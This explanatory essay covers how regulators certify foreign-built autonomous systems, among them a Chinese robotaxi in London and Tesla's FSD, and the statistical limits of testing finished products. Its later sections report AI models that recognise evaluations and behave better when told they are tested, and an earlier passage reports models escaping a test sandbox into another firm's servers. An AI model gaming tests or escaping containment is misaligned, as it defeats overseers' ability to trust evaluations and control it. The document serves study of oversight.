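# Certifying foreign-built autonomous systems when the developer's safety process cannot be inspected

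## What a regulator can and cannot see of a system built abroad

A regulator that certifies an autonomous system, such as a self-driving car, an algorithm that reads medical scans or a general-purpose AI model, decides whether it is safe enough for people to use. The regulator usually bases that decision on both the product and the way its maker designed and tested it. When the maker works in another country, the regulator often cannot inspect the design and testing process and has to decide on the remaining evidence.

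### A Chinese robotaxi in London

On 28 July 2026 the Chinese technology company Baidu began testing its driverless taxi, the Apollo Go RT6, in the London borough of Brent. The cars are collecting data and adapting to the city with trained safety operators on board, and Baidu and Lyft expect to carry the public during 2027 if regulators approve (Salisbury, *Baidu and Lyft begin London robotaxi testing*, 2026). Apollo Go's record of millions of journeys comes from China. Baidu describes the trial as the first road testing of a Chinese autonomous vehicle in London, according to TechNode's *China's Robotaxi enters London for first time* (2026). The service had already launched in Hong Kong, where traffic also drives on the left.

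Before the RT6 can carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, the national government must grant a permit and Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority, must consent. Both have little precedent to follow. The permit route opened on 15 May 2026, and by early September no operator in London had finished even its first stage, as Popa found in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (2026). The American company Waymo is also preparing a London service, according to the Associated Press' *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets* (2026), so regulators will have to assess a system with an American record too. The London Assembly Transport Committee, in *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), was unconvinced that safety claims based on studies in US cities would necessarily hold on London's roads, and the same doubt applies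 to a record from Chinese cities.

Suppose the regulators could ask Baidu for anything. Working from the outside in, they might request:

1. The car itself, to drive on a track, on public roads and in simulation.
2. Records of the car in use, in China as well as in London: distances, collisions, traffic offences, and the occasions when it stopped or needed help from remote staff.
3. The developer's own argument that the car is safe, with the test results behind it.
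4. A look at the organisation: who decides that a new version is ready, and what happens when an engineer reports a fault.
5. The source code and the trained parameters, which are the numbers that training sets and that determine how the software responds.
6. The training data and the full history of development, including failed tests and discarded versions.

British officials ask for much of the first four layers. The Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026), its guidance for applicants, describes an audit of the company's processes, a review of its safety argument and "confirmatory testing", meaning spot checks on the road, on a track and in simulation. The car must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". Officials may request further information, but the guidance does not list source code or training data as part of the assessment. They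 would therefore probably not see the deepest layers even if Baidu had built the car in Britain.

### Product evidence and process evidence

Product evidence comes from examining or testing the finished system. Process evidence concerns how people designed, trained, tested and managed it. Neither can fully replace the other. A test drive shows only how the car behaved in the situations it met on that drive. An audit can show that the developer searched methodically for dangerous situations, but that does not prove that the car can handle the ones the engineers found.

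A regulator can learn some facts about a system only from its development process. In July 2026, during an internal evaluation, OpenAI models reportedly escaped a sealed test environment and broke into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face. *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (Chatham House, 2026) notes that this happened inside a private research environment, before America's new, voluntary approval windows would have allowed an audit. Outsiders know of it mainly through the two companies' blog posts. An examiner who received only the finished models would have had no reliable way to discover it.

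Much of the process evidence reaches a regulator as either a safety case or a safety management system. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A safety management system is the organisation, rules and records by which a manufacturer finds and controls risks over a product's life. The UN vehicle rules of June 2026 make an audited safety management system compulsory, as UN News reported in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*. Those rules apply to any automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task under stated conditions. These conditions are the system's operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and places for which its makers designed it. A safety case written for a Chinese city, however good, is therefore not yet a safety case for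 Brent. A safety case also usually contains product evidence, such as test results, but spot checks are needed because the developer ran those tests and chose which to include.

Examiners can have different levels of access to the product itself. Black-box access only lets an examiner give the system inputs and see its outputs. White-box access lets an examiner study internals such as source code or trained parameters. It does not show the developer's process, because the parameters are part of the finished product. An examiner can have all of them and still know nothing about the training data or the tests the system failed during development.

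Countries also differ in when the authority checks a product. Under type approval, an authority must approve a design before the product may be sold. Under self-certification, the manufacturer declares compliance and the authority checks and enforces afterwards. According to RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, the European Union uses type approval and the United States uses self-certification. A car imported from a self-certifying country therefore comes with its maker's declaration and perhaps a road record, but no prior official approval that another authority could rely on.

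The granting authority is the regulator that examined a product and approved it, and a receiving authority is a regulator elsewhere that is asked to accept that approval. RDW was the granting authority for Tesla's FSD Supervised, a driver assistance system that leaves the human driver responsible. Its approval was at first valid only in the Netherlands, and wider use depended on a vote of the EU's member states, whose regulators were the receiving authorities. A receiving authority can choose reliance, which means using the other regulator's assessment as evidence but making its own decision, or recognition, which means accepting the other regulator's decision as if it were its own.

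### Why inspection fails

A foreign developer's safety process can be closed to a regulator for several unrelated reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing about the others.

The most obvious obstacle is a lack of legal power. A regulator's right to enter premises and demand documents generally stops at the border. The Department for Transport provides for an on-site assessment of the organisation that will run the taxis, but the people who trained the driving software may be in another country. The regulator can still refuse a permit, so it can require a visit or a document as a condition of granting one, and a company that wants the market has reason to agree. The lack of legal power therefore matters least where the permit is valuable and the threat of refusal is believable.

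Trade secrecy limits what a regulator can see of domestic systems as well as foreign ones. Training data and trained parameters are among a developer's most valuable assets, and a competitor who obtained the parameters could copy years of work. A developer may fear that a regulator's files will leak, or that a foreign government will pass them to a rival in its own country. Inspectors can reduce these risks by reading the material on the developer's premises, or by having an independent auditor examine it and report only conclusions, but both arrangements give the regulator less information than its own copy would.

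Regulators also have limited capacity to examine what developers show them. RDW issues about 50,000 type approvals a year for vehicles and components, and it spent more than eighteen months examining and testing FSD Supervised. No authority can give that much attention to more than a handful of products. Local bodies have even fewer resources. The London Assembly Transport Committee heard from Jeff Tumlin, who ran San Francisco's transport agency when robotaxis arrived there and who questioned the operators' safety claims. Hearing from him was a sensible way to learn from another city's experience, but it was not a technical examination. British inspectors would gain little from a treaty giving them access to Baidu's laboratories if they could not interpret what they found.

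Mistrust between states can defeat an inspection even when the regulator has the documents and the expertise to assess them. The regulator may suspect that the documents are incomplete or that foreign officials approved the product for political reasons, and more documents of the same kind do not remove that suspicion. The developer's government may also block disclosure. China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organisations from giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. The law could be read to cover transport regulators, so a cautious company would consult the Chinese authorities before sharing data with one.

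Some governments respond to mistrust by judging products by their origin. In July 2026 the US administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese AI models. Chatham House argued that Britain should not do the same, because a model's origin is a poor guide to how to govern it and the capacity to evaluate it matters more. This argument is persuasive for ordinary faults, which testers can find whatever the maker's nationality, but weaker for faults that somebody has deliberately hidden.

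Finally, the developer may have already released the product and owe the regulator nothing. This is usually the case with an open-weight model, an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Kimi K3, for example, is a large Chinese model that its developer promised in July 2026 to release in this form. The developer of an open-weight model doesn't need a permit, so the regulator can't withhold one to get information. A regulator can have white-box access to the parameters on the day of release and still never get an answer about how the model was trained. The robotaxi is nearly the reverse case, because officials can require Baidu's paperwork as a condition of the permit, but the company keeps the parameters. Banning an open-weight model would also mainly affect its domestic users. Chatham House cites an estimate from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz that about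 80 per cent of startups using open models depend on Chinese ones.

### Why machine learning makes the loss worse

With conventional software, a regulator that cannot inspect the developer's process can still check the system's rules if it has the code. Engineers write these rules explicitly, such as braking when an obstacle is closer than the stopping distance, so a reviewer can find a rule, check it and see what else depends on it. This is slow and error-prone for large programs, but the code still specifies the behaviour.

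Machine learning removes most of this fallback. The programmers write a function *f* with adjustable parameters θ, often millions or billions of them, and a training procedure then searches for the values that fit a set of examples best. In its simplest form the search is for

θ* = the θ that minimises Σᵢ L( f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ )

where each xᵢ is a recorded situation, yᵢ is the desired response to it, and L measures how far the system's response falls from the desired one. (Developers also train by trial and error in simulation, in which case the simulator and the scoring rule take the place of the examples.) The source code contains *f*, L and the search procedure. It does not contain θ*, and most of the behaviour is in θ*. If engineers run identical code on recordings from a different city, they get different parameters and, in effect, a different driver.

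Even an inspector who obtained every layer would struggle to establish how the car will behave. The code shows how the system learns but very little of what it has learned. Together, the code and parameters determine how the system responds to any given input, but the parameters are unlabelled numbers, and although researchers can probe them, no method yet turns them into a dependable list of what the car will do. The training data show what the system had a chance to learn, so if the recordings contain no flooded roads, the inspector has good reason to test the car on flooded roads. But the data do not show whether the system learned the right lessons from the examples it had. The data and the test history are therefore mostly useful for identifying where the weak points may be, and they are also what a foreign developer is least likely to hand over.

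Retraining is a further problem because it can change behaviour that nobody meant to change, even if the code stays the same. Evidence about a learned system therefore applies to a particular version of it. Apollo Go's cars are adapting to London as they collect data there, so the system eventually submitted for a permit may not be the one that built up the record in China. RDW similarly warns that the American and European versions of Tesla's FSD Supervised are not comparable, although they share a name.

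### The substitutes

Regulators who cannot inspect the whole process make do with the following substitutes, usually several at once.

| Substitute | What the regulator does | Evidence it supplies | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing the finished product | Runs the system on a track, on the road, in simulation or on test questions | Product evidence, often from black-box access alone | Behaviour in situations nobody tried |
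| Auditing part of the process | Reviews the safety case and the safety management system, and visits the sites that the developer opens | Process evidence, partly of the developer's choosing | Whether a sound process led to a safe product |
| Accepting another authority's approval | Relies on or recognises a granting authority's decision | Second-hand evidence, of whichever kind the granting authority gathered | How thorough the examination was, and whether it fits local conditions |
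| Tying evidence to the deployed version | Checks that the software in use is the software that examiners saw, for example by attestation, a signed statement from hardware about which software is running on it | Evidence of identity, which says nothing about safety by itself | Whether the examined version was safe |
| Monitoring after approval | Collects incident reports and operating data, and suspends or withdraws the product if necessary | Product evidence from real use | Rare failures that have not happened yet, and incidents nobody reported |
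| Setting conditions on entry | Limits places, numbers, uses or suppliers, or demands disclosure in return for access | None directly, though a condition can oblige the developer to supply evidence | How safe the system is within the limits |

The British pilot scheme uses most of these substitutes. Besides the audit and the spot checks, the Department for Transport requires operators to give initial notice of safety-relevant occurrences within 24 hours of learning of them, and to report certain hardware and software changes before making them. Officials can revoke the authorisation of an operator that breaks its conditions. Combining substitutes helps when they miss different faults, as when a collision report exposes a fault that the spot checks missed. It helps much less when the safety case, the audit papers and the incident reports all come from the same company's records. Testing the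 finished product requires the least cooperation from the developer. If the developer of an open-weight model is unwilling to cooperate, such testing may be almost all the regulator has to rely on before people start using the model.

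## How much testing the finished product can prove

When a regulator can only test the finished product, a good result is strong evidence of safety only if an unsafe product would be unlikely to achieve it. A car that drives a long way without killing anyone may be safe, or it may be dangerous and lucky. Statistics can estimate how likely a dangerous car would be to achieve the same record, but for road deaths, luck remains a plausible explanation until the cars have driven hundreds of millions of miles, far more than a test fleet can manage before release.

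### What a clean record proves

Suppose a product fails with probability *p* on each trial. A trial might be a mile of driving, a medical scan or a question put to an AI model. Suppose also that *p* stays constant and that one trial does not affect the next. The chance of *n* trials in a row without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest *p* that is still plausible after a clean run, set that chance at 5 per cent and solve:

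(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.00

For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If the true failure rate were higher than 3/*n*, the system would complete *n* trials without a failure less than one time in twenty. This is what "95 per cent confidence" means here. The probability that the rate is below 3/*n* also depends on what the examiner had reason to believe before the test, so it is not necessarily 95 per cent.

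An algorithm that reads 300 scans without an error may still be wrong on 1 per cent of all scans. An AI model that answers 3,000 randomly chosen questions without a dangerous reply may still answer one in every thousand dangerously, or a thousand a day if it gets a million questions daily.

The bound gets worse if failures occur. For rare events the number of failures roughly follows a Poisson distribution, so if the expected number is m = np, the chance of seeing *k* failures or fewer is

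e⁻ᵐ (1 + m + m²/2! + … + mᵏ/k!)

If a system fails once in n trials, the tester can claim with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below about 4.74/n. With two failures, the bound rises to 6.30/n. A tester who sees one failure therefore needs 58 per cent more trials to support the same claim as a tester who sees none. These bounds assume that trials are independent and equally risky. Real roads break those assumptions to some degree, since an icy night raises the risk of every mile driven in it.

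### Deaths, injuries and Waymo's record

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation paper by Kalra and Paddock, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. In 2013, 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, which test cars would have to drive without a death before a tester could claim with 95 per cent confidence that they were no deadlier than the average driver. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. One death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two would raise it to about 580 million.

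Showing that a car is better than human drivers takes much longer than showing that it is no worse. The last column below assumes that the car's true rate is 20 per cent lower than the human rate and that the test has an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

| Event | US human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without any such event to show a rate no worse | Miles to show a rate 20% better |
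|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not simply "drive their way to safety". They also pointed out that the human benchmark changes over time. In 1994 the American death rate had been 1.73 per 100 million miles driven.

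Waymo has since driven almost exactly the distance in their example, though by running a taxi service. By June 2026 its cars had covered 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82 per cent. The comparison counts these crashes regardless of fault.

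Waymo based the human figure on police crash records and traffic volumes for the counties where it operates, counting only passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways. It then gave more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes. Finally, it raised the human injury figure to allow for the estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. This last step favours Waymo, but without it the reduction would still be about three-quarters.

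The record is also long enough to support a strong claim about serious injuries. Waymo's rates imply three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 predicted by the benchmark. For three events, the Poisson upper bound is 7.75/n, or 0.029 per million miles, which is about one-seventh of the human rate of 0.21. The count of three may be slightly low because Waymo leaves a crash unclassified until it has the police report.

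The evidence on deaths alone is much weaker. Even if nobody had died in 271.3 million miles, the upper bound on the death rate would be 1.1 per 100 million miles, roughly the national human rate. Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because its vehicles have driven too few miles for a statistically significant one.

The results also leave out conditions that might matter to a foreign regulator. They cover only surface streets in cities without appreciable snow, and the benchmark does not adjust for time of day. They pool every software release since the driverless service began, so they describe an average across many versions. The human benchmark includes drunk and exhausted drivers, which makes it an easier standard than the "competent and careful" driver in the British pilot scheme.

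Waymo did the analysis itself, but it used crash reports that federal rules require it to file, and it publishes the data so that others can repeat the work. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body that insurers fund, made its own comparison over about 50 million driverless miles. Its study, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, takes its title from its main finding. The researchers first had to decide which crashes were serious enough that they would have appeared in police records if a human had been driving. Only 22 per cent of the 736 crashes they examined, from several companies, met that standard. A regulator who compared every minor crash in a robotaxi's log with police records of human crashes would therefore make the robotaxi look several times worse than it is.

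### What 1.6 million kilometres can show

A regulator usually sees a far shorter record than Waymo's. Before the Dutch authority approved Tesla's FSD Supervised, Tesla supplied 1.6 million kilometres of test data from EU roads, according to The Next Web's *The Netherlands becomes the first European country to approve Tesla’s FSD Supervised* (2026). If nobody died in those tests, the upper bound on the death rate is 3 divided by 1.6 million, or about 1.9 deaths per million kilometres.

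The American human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles equals 0.0068 per million kilometres, so the bound of 1.9 deaths per million kilometres is about 280 times too high to show that the system is no deadlier than an American driver. The gap is similar for Europe. *New EU figures show 3% dip in road deaths* (2026), a bulletin from the European Transport Safety Council, reports that 19,400 people died on EU roads in 2025. At the bound's rate, that many deaths would occur in only about 10 billion kilometres of traffic, or 23 kilometres a year for each of the EU's roughly 450 million inhabitants. If the actual figure is 5,000 vehicle-kilometres per inhabitant, the EU rate is about 0.009 deaths per million kilometres, and the bound is more than 200 times higher.

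Even 1.6 million kilometres without a crash of any kind would be too few to show that the system matches the human rate of reported crashes. Kalra and Paddock put the required distance at 1.6 million miles, or about 2.6 million kilometres. A human driver also supervises the system, so a clean record would be evidence about the driver and the software together. The test kilometres could still reveal common faults, such as repeatedly misreading a particular road sign. They could not establish a death rate, so the Dutch authority had to base any judgement about deaths on other evidence.

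### Why software engineers met the problem first

Engineers reached the same limit decades earlier with aircraft software, which has stricter targets. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a flight system with at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, the system would run for an average of ten billion hours, over a million years, before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the average wait to 114 years, and a single failure would still give only a crude estimate of the failure rate.

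Fixing faults as they appear and extrapolating the improvement can also require impractically long testing. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment in which programmers had removed faults one at a time. For one program, the trend implied that programmers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the target, and that the last would take about 340,000 years of testing to appear. Testing takes so long because frequent faults show up early, leaving the rare ones behind. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in some 5,000 years of running.

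Testing faster than real time helps only when the product receives inputs infrequently. If a system receives one input a day and a tester can run each input in a tenth of a second, testing to Butler and Finelli's target takes about 1.3 years. A flight control system handles ten or more inputs every second, so testing at that rate saves no time and still takes a million years.

Littlewood and Strigini put the limit in a form that is easy to remember. Suppose an observer with no prior knowledge of a system sees it run for a time t₀ without failing. The probability that it will run for a further time *t* without failing is

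t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t = t₀, this probability is one half, so a thousand hours without failure justify only even odds of another thousand. An engineer who wants even odds of a billion hours without failure must either observe a billion failure-free hours first or have strong reasons to trust the system before the test starts.

A limit on road deaths is easier to demonstrate by testing than a limit on aircraft failures. At 25 miles per hour, the death rate for human driving is about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, some 270 times the aircraft limit of 10⁻⁹. A large commercial fleet can therefore collect enough hours, but only after some authority has let it onto the road. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) suggested in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that an authority in this position could set a less demanding requirement for the early years of operation. It would then be making an open political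 decision about acceptable risk, instead of claiming that the tests had proved more than they could.

### What evidence about the process is worth

Kalra and Paddock's calculation assumes the examiner knows nothing about the car beyond its mileage. But developers take many precautions before they put a car on the road, and a regulator who can inspect those precautions already has some reason for confidence. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, developed a method they call conservative Bayesian inference to take that confidence into account.

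Bayesian inference starts from a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate before the test, and revises it using the results. Assessors usually cannot honestly specify a complete prior, and when there are few or no failures, an arbitrary choice of prior can determine the answer. Zhao and colleagues therefore require only one statement from the assessor: "I have confidence *q* that the failure rate is no higher than ε", where ε is the developer's engineering goal. They then search all the priors that fit this statement for the one that gives the least favourable conclusion.

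With no failures, the worst case is simple. It puts the whole probability *q* exactly at ε, the worst rate that still meets the goal, and the remaining 1 − q just above the rate *p* that the regulator wants to rule out. A car at that second rate is unacceptable by the smallest possible margin, so clean miles take the longest to expose it. After *n* clean miles, the confidence that the true rate is no higher than *p* is at least

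q(1 − ε)ⁿ / [ q(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − q)(1 − p)ⁿ ]

Setting this at 0.95 and solving for *n* gives, to a close approximation,

n ≈ ln[ 19(1 − q)/q ] / (p − ε)

In Zhao and colleagues' example, *p* is the human death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles and the engineering goal is a car 100 times safer. The first, last and even-odds rows below come directly from the formula.

| Confidence before road testing that the car meets the goal | Clean miles needed |
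|---|---|
| 95% | none |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 10% | 476 million |
| 1% | 699 million |

A regulator who has inspected the developer's work and can defend a prior confidence of 90 per cent needs 69 million miles of driving, which would take Kalra and Paddock's 100-car fleet about three years. A regulator abroad who could not inspect it and can defend only 10 per cent needs 476 million miles, or nearly 22 years. If the regulator can defend no prior confidence at all, the method never gives any assurance, however far the car drives.

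Even with full access to the developer's safety process, 90 per cent confidence is hard to defend. One approach is to look at how often the same development method has worked before. By a formula in Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper, an observer who starts with no knowledge of the method's success rate and sees *n* successes in *n* projects should expect the next one to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). Reaching 90 per cent requires eight successes in eight sufficiently similar projects. But success here means a car 100 times safer than a human driver, and confirming that for a single earlier car would take about 27.5 billion clean miles.

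Zhao and colleagues look for prior confidence mainly in simple safety subsystems that can stop the car without using machine learning, and that engineers can check by conventional methods. They acknowledge that how to justify sufficiently strong priors still needs investigation. One of the researchers behind the method repeated in a December 2025 post to the mailing-list thread *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that strong claims "remain hard to prove".

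The conservative method can also require more miles than the classical calculation once people have died. To show a death rate 20 per cent below the human one after 43 deaths, the classical calculation requires about 5 billion miles, while the conservative method requires 79 billion, even with 90 per cent prior confidence. The conservative method therefore helps most when the regulator has good evidence about the developer's process and the system has a clean record. A foreign regulator often lacks the process evidence.

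### Miles from an earlier version or another country

Kilometres already driven elsewhere can shorten the test, but the 3/n rule applies to them only if the same product drove them in comparable conditions. Heise's *Tesla's FSD approved in the Netherlands* (2026) noted that Tesla had earlier spoken of 1.6 million test kilometres in Europe, but at the time of the approval mentioned "billions of kilometers", presumably worldwide. If the same product had driven a billion kilometres in comparable conditions without a death, that would be more than enough to match the human rate.

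Zhao and colleagues extended their method to this problem. Suppose a car has driven 69 million clean miles in one city, which is enough to support the claim there given 90 per cent prior confidence. The developer now wants to operate it in a second city, or to replace its software. The number of further clean miles depends on how confident the regulator is that the new situation is no more dangerous than the old one:

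- With certainty, no further miles are necessary.
- With 99 per cent confidence, the car needs about 19 million more.
- With 80 per cent confidence, it needs about 170 million more.

The last figure is larger than the original 69 million because the regulator had strong direct evidence about the first version but has only a comparison for the second. The remaining 20 per cent of doubt covers the possibility that the old version was excellent and the new one is not, which no number of miles driven by the old version can rule out. If the regulator's confidence in the comparison is 10 per cent or less, the method gives no assurance in this example, however many miles the car drives.

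Confidence that earlier test results still apply after an update usually has to come from the developer, who knows what changed. The Dutch authority approved version 2026.3.6 of Tesla's software on 10 April 2026. The Next Web reported that Elon Musk had announced a coming version 15 the day before, based on a model with ten times as many parameters. Approval rules can require a fresh assessment after a change of that size, but kilometres driven with the old model are not evidence about the new one.

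A long history of improvement does not solve the problem either. Developers often report how frequently a safety driver has to take over, and that rate tends to fall as the software matures. Zhao and colleagues warn against using this trend to judge safety, because a falling rate may mean that the car is driving better or that the safety driver has come to trust it too much and no longer notices its mistakes. Even a genuine improvement is an average over many updates, and the latest update may have made the car less safe. Littlewood and Strigini made the same point about repairs to conventional software, where a bad fix can do unlimited harm and the only way to rule one out by observation is to run the repaired program for a long time.

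Crash rates differ widely between cities, even within one country. In Waymo's benchmark, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's reduction in injury crashes relative to human drivers also varies, from 65 per cent in Los Angeles to 90 per cent in San Francisco, even though all five of its cities have American road signs and traffic on the right. Regulators in London therefore have no reliable way to convert a record from Phoenix, or Apollo Go's record from China, into a crash rate for Brent. They can use such a record as a reason to allow supervised testing, but they need data from local driving before they can go beyond that.

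### What simulation and scenario tests add

Test miles accumulate much faster in simulation than on roads. By 2020 Waymo had driven about 20 million autonomous miles on roads and more than 10 billion in simulation, according to Zhao and colleagues. If simulated miles counted in full, 10 billion of them without a death would put the upper bound on the system's death rate at about 1/36 of the human rate.

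Scenario tests save effort in a different way. Instead of waiting for a child to run out from behind a parked van, the tester stages the event repeatedly, on a track or in a simulator. The results contribute to an estimate of overall risk through the sum

risk per mile = Σₛ (how often situation *s* occurs per mile) × (chance of failure in *s*)

Scenario tests measure the chance of failure in each situation. Suppose a car passes 300 varied tests of a situation that occurs once every 100,000 miles. By the 3/n rule, its chance of failure there is at most 1 per cent, so this situation adds at most one failure per 10 million miles. If every failure were fatal, that would be about nine times the death rate for human driving across all situations. Showing that this situation adds at most a tenth of the human rate would take about 27,500 tests without a failure. That is practical in a simulator but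 hardly on a track, since Tesla's track tests for the Dutch approval totalled 4,500 across all situations.

The other term in the sum, how often each situation occurs, has to come from the roads where the car will drive. Pedestrians in Brent may step into traffic more or less often than pedestrians in Wuhan, and a tester who uses the wrong frequency will get the wrong total. The calculation also omits any situation that nobody listed, however dangerous it is. Waymo, for example, reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its software in place of a driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the software avoids human mistakes, but a list of human crashes does not include the mistakes that only a machine would make.

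Simulated testing also depends on how realistic the simulator is. The virtual cameras must fail in rain as real ones do, and the virtual drivers must react to the car as real drivers would. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests that testing a complete system may be feasible where engineers can provide a realistic simulation with high confidence, but says this is difficult for autonomous vehicles because they interact continuously with so many environments. Littlewood and Strigini observed in 2011 that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests possible, and that the main doubt now concerned the test equipment and the program that checks each answer.

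For a foreign system, the simulator is often part of the process that the regulator cannot inspect. The regulator can therefore trust a developer's report of 10 billion clean virtual miles only as far as it trusts the simulator. It can check the simulator by choosing some scenarios itself, staging them on a track and comparing the car's behaviour with the developer's predictions. Good agreement would justify more confidence in the simulated miles, provided the software does not detect the test and drive differently on the track.

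## Products that behave differently when tested

The 3/n calculation describes a product as it behaved under test. An examiner who applies the result to the product in use has to assume that the product behaves the same way in both settings. That assumption is safe for a bridge or a brake pad, but it can fail for software, because software receives information about its surroundings and can respond to signs of a test.

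Suppose a product fails at rate *b* in ordinary conditions but never fails when it recognises a test. It recognises a fraction *r* of tests and mistakes a fraction *s* of real uses for tests. The examiner then measures a failure rate of (1 − r)b, while users experience (1 − s)b, so

failure rate in use = failure rate in tests × (1 − s)/(1 − r)

The upper bound on the rate of dangerous replies was one in a thousand for the AI model that answered 3,000 questions without one. If the model recognises 90 per cent of tests and never mistakes real use for a test, the bound rises to one in a hundred. If it recognises 99 per cent, the bound rises to one in ten. If it recognises every test, a clean result proves nothing about its behaviour in use.

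The correction applies only if recognising a test changes the product's behaviour. A product that recognises every test but behaves as usual needs no correction, so examiners have to measure recognition and its effect on behaviour separately.

### Volkswagen's diesel engines

From 2008 Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States that passed the official emissions test but polluted heavily on the road. American emissions rules, unlike the country's vehicle safety rules, require a government certificate before sale. In the laboratory test, the car runs on rollers while a driver follows a published schedule of speeds. In a notice of violation on 18 September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency said that the engine software detected this test from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure. The software ran the emission controls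 in full when these matched the test and weakened them at other times, so that the car emitted 10 to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs.

Outside researchers found the discrepancy without Volkswagen's help. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit, commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to drive three diesel cars on American roads in 2013 with a portable analyser attached to the exhaust. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW X5 stayed at or below the limit for most of the driving. Both Volkswagens had met the limit on rollers in the Californian regulator's laboratory. The BMW's results made it unlikely that the analyser was faulty or that no diesel could meet the standard on the road.

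These measurements did not reveal the cause. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year, and in December 2014 it began recalling about 500,000 cars for a software update. Californian officials still measured excess emissions after the update. The company admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators made clear that they would not certify its 2016 diesel models without an explanation. About 11 million cars worldwide had the deceptive software. *Impact of the Volkswagen emissions control defeat device on US public health* (Barrett, Speth and colleagues, 2015) estimated that the excess pollution from the American cars alone would cause 59 early deaths.

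In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues (2017) examined the engine software itself and found that it detected tests by comparing the distance driven since the engine started with stored profiles of official test cycles. More than 400 of the roughly 900 software versions they checked contained a potential switch of this kind. White-box access was enough to expose the switch, although the researchers already knew what to look for.

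The EU had started preparing an on-road test before the scandal, because its own scientists had measured excess emissions on the road years earlier. Since September 2017, new car types have had to pass this test as well as a laboratory test. The car carries a portable analyser and drives in ordinary traffic for 90 to 120 minutes, through towns, on country roads and on motorways. The rules at first allowed diesels to emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit of 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre, and later revisions cut this to 1.43 and then 1.1 times the limit. Manufacturers must also tell the approval authority about software that changes the emission controls outside standard conditions. Since September 2020, member states have had to test a minimum number of cars already on the market, and the European Commission can run its own tests and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per car.

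The road test varies too much for software to recognize it from a stored schedule. But the test covers only a limited range of temperatures, altitudes and driving styles, so a manufacturer knows which conditions officials will not measure.

### What AI models do when they recognise a test

Volkswagen's engineers built its switch deliberately, but a language model can recognise a test even if nobody designed it to, because its training data include descriptions of tests and because many test scenarios look contrived.

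For *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) examined several leading models before their release, including Claude Mythos 5.2, from the American developer Anthropic. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, Mythos considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend, in 96 per cent of runs of one test. The figure does not show that the model concluded it was being tested, or whether it then acted differently. Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026) reports that Chinese models are also beginning to recognise tests.

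Researchers can measure the effect by telling a model that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic models a task with a tempting illegitimate shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 per cent. The study took a few days and used a single task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

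Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that telling an agent it was under evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured did. Its success rate moved substantially in one direction when the stated objective was right and in the other when it was wrong. This is compatible with the Fable result, because the line in that experiment also hinted at what the benchmark measured. A model may detect that it is being tested without identifying what the examiner counts as good behaviour.

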